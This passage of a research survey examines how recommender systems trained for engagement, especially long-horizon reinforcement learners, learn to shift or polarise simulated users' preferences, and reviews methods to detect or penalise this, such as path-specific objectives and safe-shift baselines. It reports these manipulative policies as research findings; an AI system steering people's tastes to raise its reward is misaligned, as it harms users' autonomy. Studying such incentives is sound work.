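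Which posts get the most clicks depends heavily on the length of the episode. In an episode of fewer than 15 posts, showing the strong left user a right-wing post would never increase total clicks. In an episode of 100 posts, starting with 12 right-wing posts would get about 67 clicks rather than 40.

### Does opposing content polarise people?

The result depends on the assumption that people who see posts from the other side become keener on their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. They don't claim to have simulated the effect accurately.

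Their rule is much more specific than that finding, which was about political polarisation rather than click probabilities. Someone could become more partisan without reading more partisan news. Under the rule, 13 opposing posts are enough to double a user's probability of clicking on posts from her own side, unless she reaches the cap first. The change never fades, and her interest in opposing posts stays the same however many she sees.

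The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. Showing right-wing posts to the strong left user increases her total clicks only if each one raises her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by more than about 2.6%. The threshold is about 3.6% if the recommender has already used eight posts to identify her. If the true effect were 2%, the best policy would be to show her only left-wing posts. If right-wing posts made her more moderate, showing them would lose clicks.

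Some related evidence from real users comes from a field experiment that reranked people's feeds on X, which Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, commented on for Science Media Centre Spain (2025). People felt colder towards the other side when their feeds contained more hostile political content, and warmer when they contained less. The shift was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", which he says is roughly equivalent to three years of natural change. This shows that the ranking of a feed can affect political feelings, but it provides little support for this particular rule, because the experiment varied how hostile the content was rather than which side it came from, and feelings towards opponents are not clicks.

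If the assumption is wrong, we can learn little about political news from the sequence that Q-learning found. The general argument would still hold, because the diagram requires only that recommendations have *some* effect on preferences and that some reachable change raises the reward. We need evidence from real feeds to know whether they meet the second condition, because a simulation with an invented rule can't show this.

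Kasirzadeh and Evans seem to have moved in this direction themselves. In the 2021 version of their paper, they concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable. In the version published in 2023, they instead urge "significant caution" and describe the simulation as highly abstracted compared with a real platform.

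### Giving no credit for changed tastes

The other comparison lets users change but removes the reward for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their method is for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, where a good outcome is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily cause a bad one. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

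Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. Farquhar and colleagues score each plan as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it still responds to whether the path is actually clear.

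A recommender trained like this can follow a user's tastes when they change, but its training does not reward it for changing them. This makes it a better comparison than a recommender trained on users with fixed tastes, which may behave differently simply because its training included no changes in taste.

Formally, each action $a$ gets the score

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

which is the total reward from taking $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$, with the delicate variables $Z$ set to the values they would have had under a default action $\bar a$. For the strong left user, one could hold the click probabilities at their starting values. A left-wing post would then always score 0.4 and a right-wing post 0.1, so the polarising phase would have no advantage.

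Someone still has to decide how preferences would have changed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: assuming preferences stay fixed, assuming a natural course of change, or simulating how they would change under a trusted policy. They tried all three on the toy news site from Krueger and colleagues, where population-based training had increased the drift in users' interests. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty by providing a good service.

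All three versions slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, but loyalty changed about as fast as before. None stopped the drift in interests, and even a completely random recommender caused some, because every recommendation on this site increases interest in its topic.

The difference in drift between ordinary and path-specific training gives a rough estimate of how much the incentive to change preferences contributes. The drift that remains under path-specific training is a side effect, and it may still harm people. Removing the incentive is enough only when preferences are *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They consider stability hard to prove for any real system.

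The method is also hard to use outside a simulation. Over several steps, the score combines the effects of one action with the preferences that would have followed a different action. Experiments alone generally can't identify that combination, but a simulator can compute it because the experimenter controls both the effects and the preferences.

### Drift without planning

Preferences can also become extreme with a recommender that wasn't trained to plan ahead. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user who sees five items at a time and decides separately whether to click on each. The user's interest in item $a$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, and the probability of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. The interest changes by $\delta(a)$ if the user clicks on the item and by $-\delta(a)$ if the user sees it but doesn't click.

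Suppose $\delta(a)$ is 0.01. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by 0.0046 on average each time she sees the item. A user with an interest of −1 clicks 27% of the time, so her interest falls by the same amount on average. Small initial likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item shown infinitely often eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started.

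In their experiment, $\delta(a)$ varied between −0.01 and 0.01 across items. They say that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but this doesn't seem right for items with negative $\delta(a)$. A click on such an item lowers interest in it, as when someone tires of a song, and the equation moves interest back towards zero.

They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps and averaged the results over 30 runs. Drift was fastest with a recommender that always chose the items with the highest $\delta$, a strategy that also maximises long-term clicks in this simulation. It was slower with one that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed her the top five items. Two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while trying out less familiar items caused still slower drift, and random recommendations caused the slowest. All the recommenders except the random one soon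 narrowed their recommendations to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks.

The recommender that knew the user's current interests gave her what she liked most at each step, without planning ahead, and the preference rule made her interests drift. A long-horizon recommender would end up showing her much the same items, so an observer couldn't tell from the recommendations alone whether the drift was a side effect or preference manipulation.

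The political news simulation doesn't have this problem, because the posts that change a left-wing user's preferences are ones she rarely clicks on. A recommender that optimized only for her next click would have no reason to show them. The rule is therefore good for detecting manipulation, even if it is a doubtful description of how people respond to politics.

Jiang and colleagues also examine ways to slow the drift. Trying out random items usually helps, but it can backfire if the recommender discovers the items with the most self-reinforcing appeal. Their preferred remedy is to keep adding new items. A recommender that runs forever on a fixed catalogue must show at least one item infinitely often, but if the catalogue grows fast enough, the recommender can limit how often a user sees any one item.

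A designer can also write an aim into the recommender. *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (Mondragón Briseño, 2024) simulated readers using data from the book site Goodreads. Their preferences changed by 9.79% when the recommender covertly prioritised certain books, and by 2.58% when it didn't. The change was 4.01% when readers knew about the prioritising, and 3.64% when they also influenced one another. Because someone chose this policy, the results don't show whether a recommender would learn it. The smaller change among readers who knew also depends on how the simulation models awareness.

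### Changed clicks, unchanged tastes

Simulated users' behaviour can change a great deal even if their preferences stay fixed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user picks one item per step, based on a slightly inaccurate estimate of how much she will enjoy each item and on how high it appears in her list. New items arrive at every step.

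Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on all the data so far, including clicks influenced by the recommenders' own suggestions. To measure how alike users' behaviour became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They then compared this ratio with its value under ideal recommendations.

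With a single round of training, users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would have produced. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than that, without a matching gain in how much they enjoyed the items. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose behaviour had converged the most. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents software for such simulations, runs the same design with single and repeated training.

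Judging by clicks alone, the recommender would seem to have given everyone the same tastes. A simulation with fixed tastes shows how large this effect could be from exposure alone.

In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) measure simulated users' preferences before the recommender gets involved. In their framework, Mirror, each user first sees every document alone and scores it. The recommender then trains on these users and interacts with them. Afterwards, the researchers check how many of the clicks went to documents the user had originally favoured, and how far the user's scores for documents seen alone have shifted.

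They ran four experiments, two with hand-written users and two with users modelled from data. Higher scores on ordinary measures such as clicks were associated with more manipulation, as they define it. Some recommenders that build a single list score each document separately, while others rearrange the list to account for how documents affect one another. Those that rearrange the list tended to get more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to documents that users had originally favoured.

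One reason was that people are more likely to choose something after seeing a similar but worse alternative. A recommender can exploit this by putting a poor document next to a mediocre one, without changing the user's lasting preferences. Among recommenders that work over several rounds, those that took account of a user's recent behaviour caused larger shifts in preferences. Recommenders also manipulated more when their training data came from a more manipulative system, so manipulation can carry over from one system to the next.

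Zhu and colleagues treat more clicks with a smaller share of favourites as a sign of manipulation, but this can be misleading. Suppose a user clicks on five documents from one recommender, all of them favourites, and on eight from another, six of them favourites. The share of favourites is lower with the second recommender (75% rather than 100%), but she has found one more favourite and two other documents she may have enjoyed. Their separate measure of preference shift comes closer to measuring whether the recommender changed what she wants, because it compares her scores for documents seen alone, where the rest of the list can't influence her.

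## Learning simulated users from logs and choosing a baseline

Researchers who write their own rule for how preferences change have to assume how people respond to recommendations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed learning that response from a platform's own records instead. A company could then forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it. To judge whether that change is acceptable, the company also needs a baseline, which is a way for preferences to change that it is willing to treat as harmless.

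### Forecasting preferences under a new policy

Carroll and colleagues start with a log of the slates an existing policy showed each user and the item the user chose from each. The log doesn't record preferences, so they train a model to predict choices.

A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, reads a user's slates and choices up to step $t$. It outputs a belief about her preferences at step $t+1$, which here means a probability for each set of preferences she might have. A fixed choice model then turns this belief into a predicted choice:

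$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t+1},x_{0:t})=\sum_{u}P(x_{t+1}\mid u,s_{t+1})\,P(u_{t+1}=u\mid s_{0:t},x_{0:t}).$$

The last factor is the transformer's output. The factor before it is the choice model, which gives the probability that someone with preferences $u$ picks the item $x_{t+1}$ from the slate $s_{t+1}$. Training adjusts the transformer so that the choices users actually made get a high probability.

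Suppose viewers who have just seen several slates of knife videos then pick knife videos unusually often from an evenly mixed slate. Under the choice model, the slate's mix doesn't explain those picks, so the transformer learns to predict a stronger taste for knives after that history. It thus learns how preferences change without anyone writing down a rule. The researchers still have to supply the choice model, because otherwise the same clicks could fit many combinations of tastes and ways of choosing.

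To forecast a user's preferences under a policy $\pi'$ that nobody has deployed, the method repeats four steps:

1. The transformer reads the user's history and outputs a belief about her next preferences.
2. $\pi'$ picks a slate based on the same history.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the probabilities from the choice model.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they had really happened.

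Each run produces one possible future, and averaging many runs gives the forecast. The forecast's accuracy depends on how accurate the transformer's output is for histories that the old policies never produced. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful about the transformer's accuracy on these histories because a real platform's log would probably come from many different policies.

A forecast that starts from a user's current preferences can miss changes that have already happened. If the old recommender has pushed her to an extreme, a new one might keep her there, and the forecast would show no change. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from her later behaviour, and the other forecasts how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. The researchers train the second network to reconstruct her actual behaviour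 from her estimated initial preferences, because the logs don't record what she would have done under another policy.

### Measuring distance from a safe shift

Carroll and colleagues call a course of preference change that the tester trusts a safe shift. They measure how far a policy $\pi$ departs from it with

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T})=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

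Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ when $\pi$ supplies the slates, $u_t^{\pi}$ is her preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what her preferences would have been on the safe course. Each product is the value of the chosen item under one set of preferences, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the choices she might make, and the sum runs over all steps up to $T$. $D$ therefore measures how much more she values the items she chooses than she would have valued the same items under her safe-course preferences.

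In their experiments, preferences and items are points on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between her preferences and the item. Suppose a user's taste moves from 130° to 270° and she now chooses items at 270°. Each item is worth 1 to her but would have been worth $\cos 140°\approx-0.77$ to her earlier self, so each choice adds 1.77 to her distance from her initial preferences. If her taste had moved to 80° and she had chosen items there, each choice would have added only 0.36.

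$D$ measures whether a user's choices would also have suited the person she might otherwise have been, rather than how far her tastes have moved, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If her preferences have moved from 130° to 80° but she is choosing items at 105°, $D$ is zero, because her old and new preferences value those items equally. $D$ is negative if her choices suit the safe preferences better than her actual ones. Carroll and colleagues note that testers could substitute another measure.

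### Frozen tastes and random feeds

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, held fixed. Carroll and colleagues call this a very crude proposal. A recommender trained only to stay close to this baseline would keep recommending what people liked when they joined. For example, it would keep showing celebrity gossip to someone who liked it at first but later became interested in history.

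Their other baseline tries to allow for natural change. Ideally, it would show how users' preferences would develop if users could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can do that, so they use the preferences a user would develop with a random recommender, and call the result natural preference shifts. Random slates at least prevent the recommender from selecting content for a particular person.

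This is a doubtful stand-in for natural change, because a random feed still influences people. If a third of a platform's videos were about gambling, about a third of a random feed would be too, and any taste for gambling that people picked up from it would count as natural. People without a recommender also search, ask friends and follow particular creators, rather than browsing at random. Platforms' logs are also unlikely to contain much evidence about the long-term effects of random slates, because few platforms would want to show them to people for months.

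Both baselines can also flag beneficial changes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalise some harmless policies, and treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate.

### Three versions of the same user

The same measure can be used in training, by subtracting a penalty from engagement. Let $V_{\text{now}}$ be the total value of a user's choices under her current preferences. Let $V_{\text{initial}}$ and $V_{\text{random}}$ be the value of those same choices under her initial preferences and under the preferences she would have developed with a random recommender. The distances from the two baselines are then $V_{\text{now}}-V_{\text{initial}}$ and $V_{\text{now}}-V_{\text{random}}$. Subtracting them from engagement with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ gives

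$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)V_{\text{now}}+\nu_1V_{\text{initial}}+\nu_2V_{\text{random}}.$$

Carroll and colleagues set both weights to 1/3, so all three values count equally. This scores the same choices against the user's current tastes, her earlier tastes, and the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. A policy that changes her tastes gains on the first score but may lose on the other two. Carroll and colleagues also use the sum of the three scores to evaluate policies, because they consider it a better proxy for real value than any one score.

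### A circle of tastes

Nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences change according to a hand-written rule. They gave the learned model only these users' slates and choices, as on a real platform, and could then compare its estimates with the true preferences.

The rule is adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues in which people partly choose their own preferences. The simulated users expect future slates to be an exaggerated version of the current one. If a slate is 60% one kind of content and 40% another, they expect about 77% and 23% next time. They then tend to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy.

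All the users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. The researchers created two attractors, at 80° and 270°, by making users choose more consistently there. A number $\beta$ sets how consistently a user chooses, and it is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Suppose half of a slate is a user's favourite kind of content, worth 1 to her, and the other half is worth 0. She picks her favourite 73% of the time if her tastes are at 80°, but 98% at 270°. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from her at 270°, although 80° is much closer to where she started.

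Carroll and colleagues say they chose this setup so that a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether the method detects preference manipulation when it happens, but can't show how common such manipulation is on real platforms.

The log contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. In half of them, each slate was concentrated around a randomly chosen point on the circle. In the other half, 80% of slates contained an even mix of everything, and the rest were concentrated around random points as before. On a real platform, slates depend on what a user chose earlier, so a history full of knife videos may be a cause of someone's taste for knives or a result of it. The simulated log avoids this problem almost entirely because its slates never depended on earlier choices.

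### What the policies did to users

The learned model predicted preferences and choices in the held-out trajectories about as well as exact calculations that used the true rule. It did nearly as well when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate choice model, but larger inaccuracies made its predictions worse. It also predicted fairly well how 1,000 users would change with a random recommender, though this was relatively easy because about 40% of the slates in the log were the same even mix that the random recommender shows.

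Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, first using the true users for both training and scoring. The long-horizon policy drove users' tastes far from where they began and concentrated them in one region, and the myopic policy did the same much less strongly. With a random recommender, users' tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other attractor.

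The table shows how the three versions of the user scored the choices made under each policy, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

| Policy | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
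| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what its users ended up choosing would have had slightly negative value to them at the start. It was the best of the four policies on engagement alone but the worst on the sum.

The penalised long-horizon policy has the highest sum, but it was trained to raise that sum, so its loss of engagement is more informative. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slightly lower. Few companies would regard a 30% loss as slight, since the YouTube and Kuaishou papers report watch-time gains of under 1% as improvements.

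Under the penalised policy, users' choices also scored higher when judged by their initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), so the distance from the initial baseline is −0.93. Users' tastes had changed somewhat, but the recommender was still recommending items that suited their old ones. This is a mild case of the problem with using initial preferences as a baseline.

The penalised myopic policy is harder to interpret. It got more engagement than the unpenalised myopic policy, even though engagement made up only a third of its objective. Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, because it optimises the penalised objective only one step at a time.

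### The learned model flatters manipulative policies

A real company wouldn't know the true rule by which preferences change, so it would have to use the learned model both to train its recommender and to score it. Carroll and colleagues tested this setup with long-horizon policies. The next table compares each policy's true sum with the learned model's estimate.

| Policy | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum |
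|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalised | Learned users | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised | Learned users | 15.52 | 15.15 |

A penalised policy trained entirely on learned users scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as much as the policy trained on the true users.

The learned model also ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised, manipulative ones. It put the two penalised policies in the wrong order, but their true scores are close. It overrated the unpenalised policies by 2.58 and 3.81 and underrated the penalised ones by only 1.18 and 0.37, so the estimated gap between penalised and unpenalised policies was more than a third smaller than the true gap, whichever users the policies were trained on.

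Most of this overrating comes from the random-recommender baseline. For the unpenalised policy trained on true users, the true score under that baseline was −1.09, but the model's estimate was 2.05. For the one trained on learned users, the true score was −1.83 and the estimate was 1.48. The model must infer what a user would have become with a random feed from the behaviour of someone the policy has already changed. If it attributes part of the user's new taste to her original taste, its estimated baseline will be too close to the preferences the policy produced. That would explain the direction of the error, and Carroll and colleagues found that their network for alternative histories was generally less accurate than the others. The log may have increased the error, because it came from policies that picked slates at random and so contained little sustained pressure in one direction.

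How much this matters depends on how a company uses the model. A company choosing between a manipulative policy and a penalised one will probably choose correctly. But if it approves any policy whose estimated distance from the random baseline is below 5, it will approve the unpenalised policy trained on true users. That policy's estimated distance is $5.58-2.05=3.53$, while its true distance is $7.49+1.09=8.58$.

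### Moving to real logs

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the method could work on real data, and that checking its predictions of behaviour would give some confidence in its estimates of preferences. No published study appears to have applied the whole method to a real platform's logs. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, cite the method as an example of learning preference change from data, but use a hand-written rule instead. In their model, users' tastes move towards what is recommended, while the recommender treats those tastes as fixed. A recommender that mostly repeats what has worked can polarise its users.

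*Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) describes a recommender that tracks changes in the kinds of books people choose. It can distinguish users whose choices shift dramatically between two periods from those whose choices stay much the same. This helps the recommender keep up with its users, but it doesn't show whether recommendations caused the changes.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) looks for influence more directly, in data from Amazon's book recommendations. It uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. According to the paper, most earlier empirical work on preference manipulation used MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. Such a site has less reason to influence its users than Amazon does, so finding little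 manipulation on MovieLens may not mean there is little on commercial sites.

Real logs also have gaps that the simulated log didn't. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category shows them little of it, so it collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a campaign put more celebrity-related content in people's feeds, which produced data about preferences that had been hard for the system to learn. A user model trained only on the earlier log would have had the same difficulty learning them.

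The best recent evidence on learned users comes from online shopping and concerns behaviour rather than preferences. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated shoppers on two ranking policies that a large e-commerce platform had already compared in an A/B test, and checked how much of the real difference in click rate each simulator reproduced. The best simulator, their own, reproduced 71% of it, and the other seven ranged from 0.4% to 215%. All eight got the direction of the difference right, but most were far off on its size, roughly as in Carroll and colleagues' results.

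Their results also suggest that predicting people's next choice well doesn't ensure that a simulator will reproduce the difference between two policies. Given the same page and history as a real shopper, Zhao and colleagues' simulator predicted the shopper's next action correctly 32% of the time, and a rival called Customer-R1 was correct 31% of the time. Yet Customer-R1 reproduced only 19% of the difference between the two policies. This was a single A/B test, so the simulators might rank differently on another pair of policies. Still, the result weakens the suggestion that accurate predictions of behaviour are a good reason to trust a simulator's forecasts about a new policy.

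### Whose preferences should count?

Better data could improve the forecasts, but it wouldn't settle which baseline to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show this with a model that assumes the forecasting problem is solved, so the researchers know exactly how a system's actions can change a person's state of mind $\theta$. The person evaluates those actions using a reward function $R_\theta$, which depends on $\theta$.

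Even then, there may be no policy that is best under every reward function the person could come to have, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call normative ambiguity. In Bob's case, no policy is best for both the original Bob and the Bob who has become a conspiracy theorist. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob is right, because the same numbers could also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome.

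They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Three correspond to the three scores in the 2022 paper. The objective that scores each moment by the person's current preferences is the one that leads to Bob's conversion. They analyse this objective in a simplified model where a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that, over a long enough period, it always favours causing the change if the changed person yields a higher average reward than any policy could get without the change.

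Scoring everything by initial preferences means summing $R_{\theta_0}$ over time. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he likes, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses interest. The objective can also push people *away* from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. A system that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to become one, and once he has, he hates it. The system keeps encouraging him because it still scores the outcome by his original preferences.

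The natural-shifts objective scores each moment by the preferences that the person would probably have had if the system had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, $H$ is the number of steps, and $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is how someone in state of mind $\theta$ evaluates the system's action $a_t$ and its result. In the 2022 experiments, the random recommender served as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. This objective lets people change their minds in ways they would have anyway, but it doesn't reward helping them develop further. It doesn't protect Derek either. He would have kept wanting to be a poet if left alone, so his natural preferences favour pushing him too.

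The penalised recommender adds the three scores, which protects Bob in the original example. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that the system shows him conspiracy content for $H$ steps. His current preferences give a total of $-100+100(H-1)$, while his initial and natural preferences each give $-100H$. The sum is $-200-100H$, which is below 0 for any horizon, so the system does nothing.

But this protection depends on how strongly the converted Bob feels. If he rated the content at +300 instead of +100, the sum would be $100H-400$, which is positive after four steps, so the recommender would gain by converting him. This couldn't happen in the 2022 simulation, because every preference had the same strength. On a real platform, where some people become obsessed with what they watch, a fixed penalty might not be enough.

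A stricter option is to allow only policies that let a person's preferences develop as they would have without the system. In most of the examples that Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing. They also propose allowing influence when every version of the person agrees that the policy is at least as good as doing nothing. This would permit tutoring if the pupil is glad of the lessons both before and after them. In Bob's case, it still permits only doing nothing.

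Asking people what they want from a recommender might avoid some of these difficulties. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommenders take the answer into account. This would give users a say in how the feed affects them before it does so. But if someone has used Facebook for years, the feed may already have influenced their answer.

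## When results from simulated users can be trusted

A baseline is useful only if the simulated users change roughly as real people do. That is hard to establish because researchers have to build the simulator on an assumption about how recommendations change preferences, which is what they run the simulation to learn.

A simulation can show that a learning algorithm would exploit a given weakness if people had it. Kasirzadeh and Evans showed this for Q-learning, using simulated users who followed their rule about opposing posts. Running their simulation for longer would teach us more about Q-learning, but not whether people have the weakness.

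For a company vetting a learner, it may be enough to know that the learner exploits a weakness invented for the simulated users. Such a learner would probably exploit a real weakness of the same kind, so the company has a reason to check whether real users have one. A test that finds no exploitation is less reassuring, because real people may have weaknesses that the simulator left out.

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two models. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to find out whether a dam would improve the city's water supply. They calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and it indicated that the dam wouldn't help and would cause ecological disaster. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation looks very little like a city, but it shows that a preference for similar neighbours is enough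 to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

Schelling's model has little ecological validity, meaning that its conditions are far from those of real life, but it doesn't need much. Most simulations of preference change are like his. They are misleading when used to forecast what a platform will do to its users, because forecasting would require something closer to the model of the bay.

### Why clicks don't reveal preferences

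Learning the rule from logs doesn't remove the problem, because the same clicks can fit different preferences. Suppose a viewer chooses between a knife video and a baking video, and picks the knife video with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-bd}}.$$

Here $d$ is how much more she values the knife video and $b$ is how consistently she acts on her preferences. If $b=1$ and $d=0.5$, she picks the knife video 62% of the time. If her preference doubles, she picks it 73% of the time. But she also picks it 73% of the time if her preference stays the same and her consistency doubles, perhaps because she has started reading titles before clicking. Only the product $bd$ affects her choices, so we can't work out from her clicks which of the two changed, however many clicks we record.

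The formula is a logit model, and economists have long known about this property. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) explains that a researcher who doesn't know how much noise there is in people's choices can't distinguish one set of preferences from a scaled-up version of it. *Nested logit* (2026) makes the same point about models that sort options into groups. The usual remedy is to fix one quantity by convention. For example, *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes models that set the weight on cost to −1, so that all other preferences are expressed in money. This convention doesn't work for most feeds because they have no prices.

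Fixing $b$ is harmless when we compare a person's tastes at one moment, but it can mislead us when we measure change, because it assumes that $b$ has stayed the same. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' consistency changed along with their tastes. The learned model could handle this because the researchers told it how consistency varied and gave every preference the same strength. The operators of a real platform wouldn't know either.

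Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company could notice a bad choice model by checking how well it predicts held-out choices. But this check can't detect errors that leave the predictions unchanged, such as mistaking a rise in $b$ for a rise in $d$.

Having more kinds of video helps a little. If the viewer has become more consistent in general, all her preferences will look stronger, including her preference for soup videos over baking ones. If only her choices involving knife videos have changed, a general increase in consistency can't explain the change.

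Similarly, a model that lets exposure vary freely can attribute differences in taste to exposure, as *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) warns. Random placement or records of what people saw can separate the two. Regularisation, which steadies an estimate by penalising extreme values, can't supply the missing information. Preferring the simplest explanation isn't generally enough either, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues.

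Asking people what they would choose can help. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses their answers to account for differences between them that their actual choices don't show. This works only if the answers reflect those differences. To measure changes in what people want, researchers would also need answers from the same people at different times.

### A ladder of tests

The easiest test of a simulator is whether it reproduces aggregate patterns, such as how views are spread across videos. Many different rules of preference change could produce the same patterns, so passing this test is weak evidence for any one of them.

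Predicting individual choices held out from training is harder. But the old recommender picked the slates for those choices, so a simulator can do well just by learning which clicks tend to follow which. A company considering a new recommender needs a simulator that can predict how people will respond to a policy that isn't in the logs. Even then, the simulator might get the clicks right and the preferences wrong, because different values of $b$ and $d$ with the same product $bd$ give the same clicks.

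The most demanding test of simulated users is whether they predict preferences that researchers have measured another way, such as by asking people or by showing everyone the same fixed slate.

Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Jiang and colleagues did not try to pass any of these tests with their hand-written simulations. Carroll and colleagues ran tests on held-out choices, an unseen policy and true preferences, with fairly good results, but all three tests used simulated users in place of people. Zhao and colleagues used real shoppers but checked their behavior rather than their preferences. None of these simulators has predicted independently measured preferences in real people.

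Ordinary logs make such a test difficult. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines six months of data from a mobile news app, including profiles of 1,583 users. The app keeps only the current version of each profile, so the data don't include readers' earlier stated interests. The recommendation logs also omit some of what readers saw.

### The same comics in a different order

An experiment with real people shows the kind of data a simulator would have to match. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, paid online workers to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each one from 1 to 9. Forty people saw the five series in rotation, while another 38 saw all ten comics from one series before moving on to the next.

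Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, their average ratings should have been about equal. Instead, the rotating group rated the liberal political series 0.57 points higher, the conservative one 0.45 and the family one 0.29. The differences for the other two series were small enough to be due to chance.

The results differ by how often people read comics. Less frequent readers rated all five series higher in rotation, by between 0.55 and 1.48 points, which fits satiation, in which people enjoy something less as it is repeated. Daily readers rated all five higher in blocks, by between 0.39 and 0.69 points, which fits sensitisation, in which repetition makes people enjoy something more. A simulator that applied either rule to everyone would get the direction of the effect wrong for one of the groups.

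The split is based on small groups of 16 to 23 people. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Liu and colleagues resampled the ratings at each position separately, ignoring that each person gave ten ratings per series. The experiment also took less than half an hour. A comic may seem funnier after a political cartoon than after nine similar comics, without any lasting change in taste.

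### Swapping one psychological rule for another

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that rules of preference change should be based on effects psychologists have observed. They turn three such effects into formulas and run the same recommenders on each. In the table, $u_t$ stands for the user's preferences, $v_t$ for the item she sees and $\gamma$ for the strength of the effect.

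| Effect | Change in preferences at each step | Result when the recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often | $\gamma(v_t-u_t)$ | Her taste settles on one item |
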